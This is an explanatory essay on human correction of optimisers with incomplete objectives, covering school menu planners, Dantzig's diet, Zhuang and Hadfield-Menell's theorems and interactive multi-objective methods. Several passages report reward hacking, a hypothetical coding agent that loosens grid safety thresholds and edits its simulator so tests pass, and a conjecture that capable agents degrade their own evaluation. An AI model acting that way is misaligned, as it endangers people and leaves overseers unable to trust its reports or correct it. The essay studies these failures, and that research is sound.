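# How humans correct AI optimisers for criteria the measured reward leaves out

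## What a human corrects when an optimiser's objective is incomplete

An optimiser is any automated process that repeatedly changes a solution, policy or program to raise a score. Examples include timetabling software and the training procedure that adjusts a language model until people rate its answers more highly. The score measures only the criteria someone built into it, but the person who has to use the result usually cares about others too. So people intervene even when the score is rising, by restating what they want, ranking the outputs, changing how the score is calculated or stopping the run.

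Most optimisers produce a candidate solution, score it, then repeatedly change and rescore it until they run out of time or stop finding improvements. A school lunch planner is a convenient example because anyone can judge its output. Ramos-Pérez, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Application of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for Planning Healthy and Balanced School Lunches*, built one around the canteen recommendations of the Canary Islands government. Each candidate is a menu with a starter, a main course and a dessert for each school day. The database's 67 courses allow about 6 × 10¹⁹ menus for a five-day week. The program keeps a population of menus, swaps courses between pairs of them, occasionally replaces a day's meals at random, and favours the menus with better scores. Each run in the experiments made 400 million evaluations without serving any of the menus to children.

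The planner minimises both the menu's cost and a repetition score, which adds up penalties for serving the same course or food group again too soon. Nutrition is a constraint, so energy and 21 nutrients must each fall within a range over the whole plan, and the program repairs any menu that falls outside these ranges. A day with little iron is therefore acceptable if the other days make up for it.

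The measured objective is the score or set of scores the optimiser receives, which for this planner covers cost and repetition. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, it is called the measured reward. An omitted criterion is something the human cares about that the measured objective leaves out, such as whether the children like the food, whether or not anyone could put a number on it. True utility is how good an outcome is by everything the human cares about, both measured and omitted. The decision maker is the person whose judgement settles which solution is best, perhaps the head cook here. A correction is any human act during or between runs that changes what the optimiser does next, including stopping it.

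### Comparing candidates on two scores

Take three invented ten-day menus:

| Menu | Cost | Repetition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 12 |
| C | 11 | 14 |

Menu B is cheaper and less repetitive than C, so B dominates C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is cheaper and B is less repetitive. In general, if we want to minimise scores f₁ to fₘ, solution x dominates solution y when fᵢ(x) ≤ fᵢ(y) for every i and fᵢ(x) < fᵢ(y) for at least one. The scores of the solutions that no other solution dominates, here A and B, form the Pareto front, or trade-off surface.

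A scalarisation is a rule that combines several objectives into the single number a solver often needs. Cost plus half of repetition gives 18 for A, 16 for B and 18 for C, so B has the lowest total. Cost plus a tenth of repetition gives A the lowest total. No positive weights in such a sum can give C the lowest total. But C may still be a near-optimal solution, which means its measured score is within a stated margin of the best one found. Under the first rule, a margin of 15 per cent includes both A and C.

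Now suppose the cook picks C. That may be the right choice if the children leave half of menu B on their plates, even though it is a mistake by the two scores. Shavarani, López-Ibáñez and Allmendinger (2022), in *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction*, point out that a preference for a dominated solution can look irrational because the model lacks the feature on which that solution is better. They use the school planner as their example and add the harder case of a person who finds a menu unappealing but cannot justify that judgment. The case is hypothetical, but they offer a plausible guess that the problem might lie in how the planner scores repetition. It combines the repetition of ten food groups into one number with preset penalties (3 for meat, 0.1 for vegetables), so no separate score would show a person's preference for one kind of food.

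They use the term "hidden objective" for something that matters to the decision maker but that the optimiser ignores. This is narrower than an omitted criterion, because their method infers hidden objectives from a person's rankings by choosing from a list of potential objectives that already have formulas.

### Why criteria go missing

Some criteria are missing because nobody thought of them when the model was built. Shavarani and colleagues note that the decision maker may not have been involved at that stage.

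Other criteria are hard to measure. Their second example is a robot whose designers can score its speed and accuracy, while a human judges which behaviour is better by watching it move. Food has many such criteria. Ramos-Pérez and colleagues list earlier planners that scored flavour or restricted the predominant colour of a meal, and Marcelino, Martins and colleagues (2023) require "harmony of preparations" in menus for Brazilian schools. People have found a number or a rule for each of these, though a flavour score may not track flavour well. Where no formula works, developers can train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to predict how a human would score an output, but its predictions are imperfect.

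Some omissions are deliberate. The school planner leaves out individual preferences because it serves a group. A more general reason to leave out objectives is that, according to Shavarani and colleagues, both the running time and the number of solutions needed to cover the Pareto front grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

It helps to know why a criterion was left out. If it was forgotten, the person may remember it as soon as they see a result that violates it. If it is hard to measure, it will stay outside the score, so somebody has to keep judging outputs. If it was omitted deliberately, a careful modeller can write it down and check for it before anyone accepts a result.

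### How much people leave off their own lists

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to ask the decision maker for a full list of objectives at the start. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well this works. They asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in a decision they knew well. The students then ticked the objectives relevant to them on a master list of about 30 and matched these to their own lists. Any ticked item they could not match was an objective they recognised but had not listed themselves.

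| Decision | Usable participants | Relevant objectives (average) | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each study, participants had missed more than half of what they later called relevant. The internship study is the most telling because its students were making the choice at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people, but none of this made a visible difference.

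The missing items also mattered to the participants. In the first study, 71 per cent of participants had failed to list at least one of their own top five objectives. The second study put a week between listing and ranking so that people would forget which items were their own. In that study, 79 per cent had missed at least one of their top five, and 35 per cent had missed their single most important objective. The internship students rated the objectives they had listed at 7.4 on a nine-point scale and the ones they had only recognised at 6.8.

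Participants may have ticked too many objectives because they were given a list. Bond and colleagues answer that participants were anonymous and that items ticked for show would be unlikely to get high ratings. They also included a bogus objective in the internship ratings, and it averaged only 2.9. This is good evidence that participants paid attention when rating, but the bogus item was not on the checklist, so it does not directly test over-ticking. A more important limitation for optimisation is that the studies count means as well as ends. Someone who lists "a good job afterwards" and later ticks "networking contacts" is counted as having missed an objective, though an optimiser with a good measure of the first might lose little by lacking the second. Bond and colleagues also say they have no direct evidence that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions.

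One case comes from outside the classroom. In the 1990s Keeney interviewed 12 executives to work out the objectives of a new software company belonging to Seagate, the disc-drive maker. Together, the interviews produced 39 specific objectives. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half, even though Keeney had prompted them by category and sent each a written list to amend. The managers as a group agreed that the combined list was what the company wanted, but it is less clear whether each executive would have endorsed every item.

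Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found in *Improving the generation of decision objectives* that people produced more objectives, without lowering their quality, when they saw category names or when someone challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. Other aids, including sample objectives, helped less.

People who build optimisation models for a living also run into this problem. Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025), in *It Was a Magical Box*, interviewed 15 developers of such models in fields from defence to health care. A transportation analyst with more than a decade of experience told them that "99% of the time, something was not included in the model" as far as the customer was concerned. The customer objects that the plan is impossible, and the analyst replies that nobody had mentioned the missing requirement. The 99% is a figure of speech, but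 others described the same cycle. Seven of the 15 said that they find missing requirements by showing candidate solutions to experts in the field. One, who worked in education, thought a concrete solution was the best way to get people to ask whether it would really work for them.

This fits the laboratory result fairly well. Like the master list, a candidate solution can let a person recognise a criterion instead of having to recall it. It is a less complete cue, however, because a menu without clashing flavours will not remind anyone that flavours can clash. The person must also be able to understand the candidate. Large solutions were opaque to the developers' clients, so the developers had to use small instances and drawings or sample timetables.

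The interviews also show that developers sometimes leave out parts of a problem to save effort. One developer's first model ran for more than 24 hours, so the team had to split the problem into stages and accept approximate methods. Another solved an easier version with fewer constraints when the full one was too slow. The sample is small, and six of the 15 interviewees were doctoral students. Lawless and colleagues did not interview any clients, so the account of what clients forget comes entirely from the interviewees.

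### Omission and reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. People often confuse it with omission, which means leaving a criterion out of the score. An old story shows the difference. George Dantzig invented the simplex method, the classic procedure for linear programming (choosing quantities to optimise a linear score under linear limits). In the early 1950s his doctor told him to lose weight. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) describes giving a computer data on over 500 foods, capping the diet at 1,500 calories a day, and having the program maximise the feeling of being full. He measured fullness as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

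The first diet looked odd but edible, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so every gallon counted as solid food. This is reward hacking, because the score went up through a data error. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list, and the next diet included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. The nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and his doctor told him this was because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. The people who wrote the requirements had relied on eaters to limit their own salt, but the computer program now choosing the diet had no such limit.

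One way to tell a mismeasured criterion from an omitted one is to ask whether the complaint would remain if the score perfectly measured what it was meant to measure. In a diet optimised for fullness, correcting the figure for vinegar's water content removes vinegar from the diet, but even a perfect measure of fullness would not account for salt. An omission can also do harm without any hacking, as when a school menu scored on cost and variety is cheap and varied but joyless.

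They overlap where a score stands in for something hard to measure. Dry weight was a proxy for fullness, and whatever else makes a meal filling was an omitted criterion, so a heavy, dry food could score well without being satisfying. The bouillon cubes were arguably a case of both. In either case, searching harder tends to make the result worse, and a body of theory addresses when it does.

### Where a person can intervene

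Dantzig's story continues through two more diets, and between them he and his wife Anne used most of the available points of intervention. Software tends to offer fewer. *An interactive optimization framework for incorporating a broader range of human feedback* notes that earlier systems mostly ask users for one type of information, or else leave them to modify the model by hand. A person can act on:

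- The objective. Dantzig had replaced cost with fullness before the first run, and a canteen manager can raise the penalty on meat. This suits criteria that someone can express as a number.
- The constraints. Dantzig capped bouillon cubes at three a day and then, after a diet with two pounds of bran, capped bran too. A cap is quick to add but removes one symptom at a time. The next diet was almost the same, with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran.
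- The starting point. A nutritionist could have the planner begin from a menu that children already like. The score stays as it was, so a long search may drift away from whatever made that menu popular. In a linear program like Dantzig's, the starting point has no effect on the best attainable score.
- The choice among candidates. Anne Dantzig read through the computer's menus and found some good ideas in them for a diet of her own. She needed no formula for this, though she could judge only the menus the program had produced.
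- Stopping. After the molasses she ended the experiment and put her husband on her diet, and he lost 22 pounds. Stopping requires no account of what is wrong, which makes it available even to someone who cannot explain the objection. It also leaves the model as it was, so a later run will have the same gap.

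## Why an incomplete objective turns harmful and when regular correction prevents it

An incomplete objective does no damage while the optimiser can improve the measured criteria without taking resources from the omitted ones. A canteen that finds a cheaper supplier of the same carrots saves money without making anyone's lunch worse. Damage becomes likely when the measured and omitted criteria compete for something scarce, because the optimiser can then keep raising its score by taking from whatever the score leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition mathematically and shows when a fixed objective is bound to leave the human worse off, and when a human can avoid this by repeatedly changing the objective.

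### A model with scarce resources

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), each giving the level of one attribute the human cares about. True utility U(s) is continuous and goes up whenever any attribute goes up. A second continuous function, R(s), compares what a state uses with the resources available, and only states with R(s) ≤ 0 are possible. R also goes up with every attribute, so improving any attribute uses resources. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ.

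The human can change the world only through the optimiser and cannot write down all of U. So the human picks J of the L attributes, where J < L, and gives the optimiser a measured objective that depends only on those. The optimiser then moves gradually through possible states until the measured objective reaches its maximum, or keeps increasing it forever if there is no maximum. The omitted attributes make no difference to its score. The model assumes that the score tracks the chosen attributes perfectly, so it leaves out measurement errors like Dantzig's vinegar.

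Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos a user sees. Its designers care about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D), and their true utility is A + B + C + D. The model represents limited user attention and screen space as the constraint A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers optimise only A + B.

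In this invented example, A and B start at 1 and C and D start at 7, as they might in a chronological feed with plenty of diversity but little revenue. These values use the whole budget of 100. We assume that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the optimiser raises A and B equally, lowers C and D equally and wastes none of the budget.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Measured objective | True utility |
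|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, optimising A + B also raises true utility, from 16 to a peak of 20 when all four attributes reach 5. True utility then falls, returning to 16 at (7, 7, 1, 1) and ending the run below where it started. The measured objective rises throughout, so someone watching only that number would not see the decline.

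This happens because each further point of revenue reduces diversity by more than the last. At the start, diversity falls by a seventh of a point for each point that revenue gains. At (7, 7, 1, 1), it falls by seven points for each point gained. Raising the measured objective by its last 0.14 takes a total of two points from diversity and well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran their example with every possible pair of measured attributes, and each pair eventually produced a loss.

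### When the loss is certain

By Theorem 1, if the state settles, every attribute the reward omits ends at its lower bound. Suppose the optimiser has stopped while diversity, an omitted attribute, is still above its minimum. It could raise the score by lowering diversity slightly and using the freed resources to increase revenue, so it cannot have finished. This alone doesn't prove harm, since the minimum might be tolerable.

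Theorem 2 gives the conditions for harm. Pick any level of utility u, however low. The first condition is that the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set, which here means that the set includes its boundary and does not run off to infinity in any direction. Loosely, if you push the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or bad. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute has a low enough lower bound. When both hold, true utility eventually falls below u, whichever attributes the human chose and whatever route the optimiser takes. (If the score keeps slipping back on its way up, true utility may recover for a while between falls.)

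The proof starts with the acceptable states, those with utility of at least u. Compactness guarantees that one of them has the highest measured score. Lowering an omitted attribute in that state frees resources to raise a measured one. If the lower bound leaves room for this change, the new state is possible and scores higher than every acceptable state. An optimiser that raises the score as far as possible must therefore eventually pass the highest acceptable score, and by then utility is below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. Without compactness, they can construct a measured objective and a route that maximises it while utility keeps returning to at least u.

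Compactness rules out cases like the following. Suppose there are only two attributes, utility is A + B and the resource limit is A + B ≤ 10. Giving up a point of B always allows one more point of A, so an optimiser that maximises A can lower B forever while utility stays at 10. The optimiser causes harm only if the trade gets worse as it continues, either because each extra point of A adds less utility than the last or because it requires giving up more B.

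The loss is unlimited only if the omitted attributes can fall without limit. In the recommender example they cannot fall below zero, so the loss stops at 14.1. The zero bound also keeps the example within the model's assumptions, because a sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is positive.

In the public reviews from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one referee thought the theorem came close to restating its assumption. In the referee's paraphrase, moving arbitrarily far reduces utility arbitrarily unless one can move arbitrarily far without reducing it. This is a bit harsh, because the theorem covers every incomplete objective and every optimiser at once, but the result does depend heavily on the assumption that everything is increasing. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer (2020) acknowledged doubts about how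 the results apply to current systems, but favoured the paper for turning "accepted lore" into formal results.

### Harm in other models

Other theorists have reached less pessimistic conclusions by changing the assumptions. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an AI agent that divides a fixed amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which the evaluation covers. They draw on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 economics research, which showed that workers with several tasks shift effort towards the ones their employer can measure.

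In their model, λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how far the agent follows the evaluation instead of the human's real goals. A dimension with true weight w gets an effective weight of (1 − λ)w if the evaluation misses it, and λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation rewards it with weight r. The missed dimensions therefore get less effort than they should. But quality starts at zero and effort can only add to it, so the agent leaves no one worse off than if it had done nothing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser, by contrast, starts in a world that already contains valuable things, and can use them up.

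Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that theorists too often compare an outcome with the best one possible, which cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a harmful one. They propose two other reference points. "Baseline value" is what the human would get if nobody deployed the agent. "Orthogonal value" is what the human would get from a world arranged without regard to human preferences. An outcome below baseline is detrimental, and the further it falls from baseline towards orthogonal value, the more catastrophic it is.

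If the feed's utility would have stayed at 16 without the optimiser, the state (6, 6, 3.7, 3.7) is suboptimal but still an improvement, while the final state is detrimental because its utility is below 16. A state drawn uniformly at random from all possible states has an expected utility of about 13.6, so on this rough comparison the run ends about three-quarters of the way from 16 down to 13.6.

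Other models, without a resource constraint, study Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They treat the gap between the measured score and the true goal as random. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) represents harder optimisation by raising a threshold and considering only cases that score above it. In the harmful kind of Goodhart's law, the expected value of the true goal falls as the threshold rises.

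Whether an incomplete objective turns harmful depends on what produces extreme scores. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the error, meaning that extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors. As the error's tail gets heavier, optimisation becomes useless and then harmful. So an incomplete score does not always lead to harm. It does in Theorem 2 because the theorem assumes that the optimiser can always raise the score by giving up something the human values.

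A second paper by the same three researchers, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), returns to a pessimistic conclusion with a different argument. It derives a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a fixed, outcome-based objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it. The bound is the product of two factors. One grows as safe outcomes become rarer among all outcomes. The other is 1/p, where p is the highest chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that it could bring about any particular outcome. The bound includes 1/p because a designer who names one safe outcome also needs alternatives in case the agent can't reach it.

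Marklund and colleagues suggest that the information required for a coding agent could be terabytes multiplied by millions or billions, but their bound reaches terabytes only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for optimising an arbitrary objective and a p of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than a third of a megabyte. The main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, though they argue that some ability to generalise would not change the result much.

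Their hypothetical case is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A human who noticed could patch the objective, but each patch removes only one failure, like Dantzig's caps on single foods, and Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

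They do find that a weak enough optimiser can improve on the starting point even with a flawed objective, which fits the first half of the recommender run. They leave open whether a stronger optimiser could use a flawed objective safely if it were continually updated.

### Changing the objective as the state changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse updating in their simpler model. At regular intervals of length δ, the human sees every state so far and chooses whether to keep the measured objective, replace it or switch the optimiser off, and the optimiser obeys. From here on they also assume that U is concave and R is convex (loosely, that benefits do not accelerate and costs do not level off).

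This isn't enough by itself. Proposition 3 considers an optimiser that gains a tiny amount ε of a measured attribute while destroying 1/ε of an omitted one. Its score is rising, so it satisfies the model's assumptions, but running it for any length of time could be disastrous. If the human knows nothing about how the optimiser behaves, the only plan that rules out a loss is to switch it off immediately, which gains nothing.

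They therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which never destroys resources needlessly. More exactly, it won't move to a state if another possible state scores at least as well, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less. An efficient recommender can still cut diversity, but only to get more revenue or engagement.

The human then needs a way to choose which attributes to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of attribute i as

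(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂R/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resource spent on that attribute. In the recommender example an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources from the second pair to the first is a bargain. If the designers had chosen C + D instead, utility would have fallen from the first step.

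Proposition 1 shows that Theorem 2's compactness condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that U and R are sums of separate terms for each attribute and that raising an attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. Harm can also occur when these conditions aren't met.

Under Theorem 3, the human should measure the J attributes with the highest sensitivities and score them using the true utility function U, with the omitted attributes held at their current levels. Close enough to the current state, any move by an efficient optimiser that raises this score also raises true utility. This is because the optimiser moves resources from the omitted attributes to the measured ones, which return more utility per unit. The gain grows in proportion to the size of the shift. Sensitivities change along the way, but the error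 from ignoring this grows with the square of the shift, so a small enough shift is still a net gain.

The guarantee needs a clear gap in sensitivity between the attributes inside the measured objective and those outside it. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, so there is no gap and the human should stop. That is the best possible state, but the method can also stall before reaching it. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. A human who can measure only two of them has no safe choice, because the optimiser might take resources from the third, even though some could be spared from well-being. Utility then stays at 19.2.

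### The cost of checking too late

Theorem 3 guarantees improvement only near the state at the last check, so the state must not move too far between checks. By Proposition 4, if the state moves slower than ε and the human checks every δ units of time, it moves less than εδ between checks. Each interval brings an improvement as long as every state within that distance is inside the safe neighbourhood. A faster optimiser therefore needs more frequent checks.

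Suppose that revenue and engagement in the recommender each rise by one point a day. A human who checks every day or every two days can stop on day 4, when utility peaks at 20. A human who checks every three days first looks on day 3, when both attributes are at 4 and utility is 19.7. Those two attributes still have the highest sensitivities (0.125 against 0.086), so leaving the objective alone seems right. By the next check, on day 6, both are at 7 and utility has fallen back to its starting value of 16. The human chose the right attributes to increase but let the optimiser increase them for too long. Stopping on day 3 would have kept almost all the benefit.

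The speed limit applies to the whole state, including the parts nobody measures. In this run, the measured objective, A + B, rises by exactly two points every day, while diversity falls by 0.2 on the first day and 2.7 on the sixth. A cap on the growth of A + B would therefore apply equally to both days.

The model may also understate the harm of a late check, because every change in it can be reversed. At (7, 7, 1, 1), the human could switch the objective to C + D, and an efficient optimiser would move the system back towards the peak. Users who have left a real site may not come back when it changes its ranking rule.

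### Keeping the omitted attributes fixed

Instead of checking often, the human could prevent the optimiser from changing any attribute its objective omits. Proposition 2 shows that this works if it is possible. When the omitted attributes stay at their starting levels and the measured objective is U with those levels filled in, the score equals true utility at every state the optimiser can reach, so raising the score always raises true utility.

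Holding the unmeasured attributes fixed may also be useless. If C and D are fixed at 7 in the recommender example, they use 98 of the 100 units. The remaining units can't raise A + B above its current value of 1 + 1, so optimising it achieves nothing. All of the earlier gain came from giving up some diversity and well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's best result, Proposition 5, combines this restriction with regular changes to the objective. At each step, the human measures only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one and holds the rest fixed. From (1, 1, 7, 7), the optimiser first trades revenue against diversity until both reach 5, giving (5, 1, 5, 7) and a utility of 18. It then trades engagement against well-being and reaches (5, 5, 5, 5), with a utility of 20.

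Each step includes the least sensitive attribute because it can be reduced with the least loss of utility. Utility never falls during these steps, so it converges. At the limit all sensitivities are equal, because otherwise another trade would raise utility, and under the assumptions about U and R no possible state is better. The method would not stall at (4, 4, 4, 7.2), since it would trade well-being for one of the other attributes. It also removes most of the danger of checking late. Because everything else is held fixed, the optimiser can't overshoot a trade, and a human who checks slowly only delays the improvement.

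The difficulty is getting an optimiser to leave alone a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried to do this with impact measures, which penalise large changes in general. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe one called Attainable Utility Preservation. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which need not match what anyone actually wants. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total reward the agent could still achieve after taking action a in state s. With a₀ as a baseline action such as doing nothing, the penalty is

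Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

The agent then maximises its ordinary reward minus λ times this penalty, after rescaling. The hope is that actions which greatly change what the agent could achieve on many arbitrary goals will probably also affect the things people care about, so penalising these actions protects those things without anyone having to list them. Overman and Bayati note three weaknesses. Someone has to compute the optimal values for every auxiliary reward, there is no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety, and the method gives no guarantee about how often the agent will still cause harm.

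The choice of baseline matters too, because the world changes by itself. One NeurIPS referee gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not in the objective. An optimiser required to hold every omitted attribute constant would have to keep cutting the tree. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) avoids this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that same moment, so the agent isn't penalised for the tree's own growth. It also penalises only negative effects, whereas Attainable Utility Preservation penalises changes in either direction. These changes resolve the tree problem, but the exact equality between score and utility, on which Proposition 2 depends, no longer holds.

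### What the human has to know and be able to do

The same referee made a more basic objection, that the interactive method needs U and R to calculate sensitivities. If the human knew U, they could give it to the optimiser and there would be no problem to solve. A partial answer is that the method needs only local judgements. At the start of the recommender run, a designer has to see that a little more revenue is worth the diversity lost at that point. That is much easier than writing down how every possible feed compares with every other.

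But the designer must still think of diversity to make the comparison, and Bond and colleagues found that people can forget even their most important objective. Importance differs somewhat from sensitivity, because a vital attribute can have a low sensitivity while there is plenty of it, but the most sensitive attribute could easily be one the designer forgets. A designer who corrects the recommender attentively but never considers well-being could end up with the other three attributes at 5.8 and well-being at zero. Utility would then be 17.3, which is better than with no correction but well short of 20.

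The model also assumes that the human sees the complete state at every check, which is optimistic when some attributes are hard to observe at all. Wang and Huang give a reason to expect full observation to get harder as AI agents acquire more tools. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and that a share of the pairs of tools add another, because one tool's output may be wrong for the next. If every pair interacts, 10 tools bring at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. Evaluators who can cover five dimensions per tool would then cover at most 91 per cent of the dimensions with 10 tools and 10 per cent with 100. This count treats trivial and vital dimensions alike, so an evaluator who picks well could do better than the percentages suggest.

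Finally, the optimiser has to let the human intervene. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build obedience into the model and say that real systems would have to preserve it. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial formal analysis, that past some level of capability, agents will go from exploiting gaps in their evaluation to degrading the evaluation itself. If agents did this, the human could no longer rely on the regular checks in Proposition 4 to decide when to change the objective.

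Even if all these assumptions hold, the results show that regular correction can be enough but not that it is necessary, as a referee pointed out. Proposition 2 gives a way to avoid harm without any correction during the run. The 2021 version of the paper claims only that some interaction is "desirable". Another referee doubted that a fixed list of numbers leading to a single value could represent human preferences in broad tasks, which tend to involve several objectives and only a partial ordering of outcomes. Someone with such preferences can't calculate a sensitivity until they decide how much of one objective they would give up for another.

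## Steering among the measured objectives

Few people can say how much a minute of delivery time is worth, but most find it easier to compare two actual plans. Interactive multi-objective optimisation relies on this. The program shows the decision maker a solution, uses their reaction to build a new scalarisation, solves it and shows the result, repeating until the person is satisfied or gives up. Without this loop, the person must either fix the weights before the first run, when they know least about what is possible, or search afterwards through the whole Pareto front, which can contain thousands of points.

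Ceyhan (2026), in *ParetoChat*, gives an example with 14 possible delivery plans, each with a total cost and an average delivery time. Four of them are dominated. These are the other ten:

| Delivery time (minutes) | Cost (€) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 100,000 |
| 34 | 25,000 |
| 35 | 14,000 |
| 36 | 9,000 |
| 37 | 8,000 |
| 38 | 6,000 |
| 39 | 5,000.5 |
| 40 | 5,000.4 |
| 45 | 5,000.2 |
| 49 | 5,000 |

### Turning a preference into one number

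The simplest scalarisation is the weighted sum. For objectives f₁ to fₘ that we want to minimise, the solver looks for the solution x that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢfᵢ(x), with every wᵢ > 0.

With two objectives, only the ratio of the weights matters, so a manager can think of that ratio as a price per minute. The 37-minute plan saves €1,000 compared with the 36-minute plan, so it has the lower total only if a minute is worth less than €1,000. It costs €2,000 more than the 38-minute plan, so it beats that plan only if a minute is worth more than €2,000. No price satisfies both conditions, so a weighted sum can never select the 37-minute plan, even though no other plan dominates it.

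Such points are called unsupported, and the 45-minute plan is another one. They sit in dents in the Pareto front, which are common when the choices are discrete, as in assigning couriers to orders. For a manager who has promised delivery within 37 minutes and has €8,500 to spend, the only acceptable plan is an unsupported one, so no choice of weights will select it.

An achievement scalarising function can reach these points. The decision maker names a desired level rᵢ for each objective, and together these levels form a reference point. The solver then minimises

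maxᵢ wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − rᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ wᵢ(fᵢ(x) − rᵢ),

where ρ is a small positive number. The first term is the largest overshoot on any objective, with the weights putting euros and minutes on a common scale. The second term mainly breaks ties, so that the solver doesn't return a plan when another is equally good on the worst objective and better elsewhere.

Suppose the manager asks for €7,000 and 36 minutes, which no plan offers, and counts €1,000 over target as equal to one minute over. The 36-minute plan meets the time target but is €2,000 over on cost. The 38-minute plan is under the cost target but two minutes over on time. The 37-minute plan is €1,000 and one minute over, and it is selected because its largest overshoot is the smallest of the three. Minimising a weighted sum at the same exchange rate would have selected the 38-minute plan. If the manager dislikes the result, they move the target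 and solve again.

### What the decision maker supplies

Wierzbicki proposed this use of reference points in 1982. Ceyhan notes that people often find target levels easier to interpret than weights. Other methods differ mainly in the kind of feedback they accept.

In the method Geoffrion, Dyer and Feinberg published in 1972, the decision maker states local trade-offs. A manager looking at the 36-minute plan might be willing to pay €6,000 to save one more minute. The 35-minute plan costs only €5,000 more, so the program moves to that plan. Saving the next minute would cost €11,000, so the manager has to reconsider what a minute is worth. The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper needs to make the same kind of local judgement to compare sensitivities.

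Zionts and Wallenius (1976) let the decision maker choose between pairs of solutions instead. Suppose a manager's preferences follow a weighted sum. If they prefer the 36-minute plan to the 38-minute plan, they must value a minute at more than €1,500. If they also prefer the 36-minute plan to the 35-minute plan, they must value a minute at less than €5,000. The program keeps the weights that fit the answers and uses them to generate better alternatives. But a manager can rationally prefer the 37-minute plan to both its neighbours, and no weights fit those answers.

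In STEM (1971), the decision maker looks at a compromise solution and says which objectives may get worse, and the program narrows the search accordingly. NIMBUS, developed by Kaisa Miettinen, extends this by having the person classify every objective under one of five instructions: improve it, improve it up to a stated level, keep it as it is, let it worsen to a stated bound, or let it change freely.

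Starting from the same 36-minute plan, the manager classifies cost as something to improve and lets time worsen to 37 minutes. The solver brings cost as close as it can to its best possible value, €5,000, while keeping cost at or below €9,000 and time at or below 37 minutes. It returns the 37-minute plan at €8,000. If the manager then allows 38 minutes, the cost falls to €6,000. The second extra minute saves twice as much as the first, which the manager could not have known before running the solver. A later version of NIMBUS solves up to four different scalarisations of the same classification and shows all the results.

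All these methods start from a reasonable solution, so improving one objective usually means giving up some of another. NAUTILUS, from 2010, starts from a deliberately poor point. In the delivery example this could be €100,000 and 49 minutes, the worst values in the table. Moving halfway towards the 36-minute plan gives €54,500 and 42.5 minutes, which improves both. The move also rules out some plans, and the fastest one within those limits now takes 34 minutes. The person can see options disappearing and change direction before reaching the Pareto front.

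### Learning a preference from comparisons

Pairwise choices can be useful without assuming a weighted sum of the objectives. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) uses them to build a decision tree that divides the objectives into ranges and ranks the ranges.

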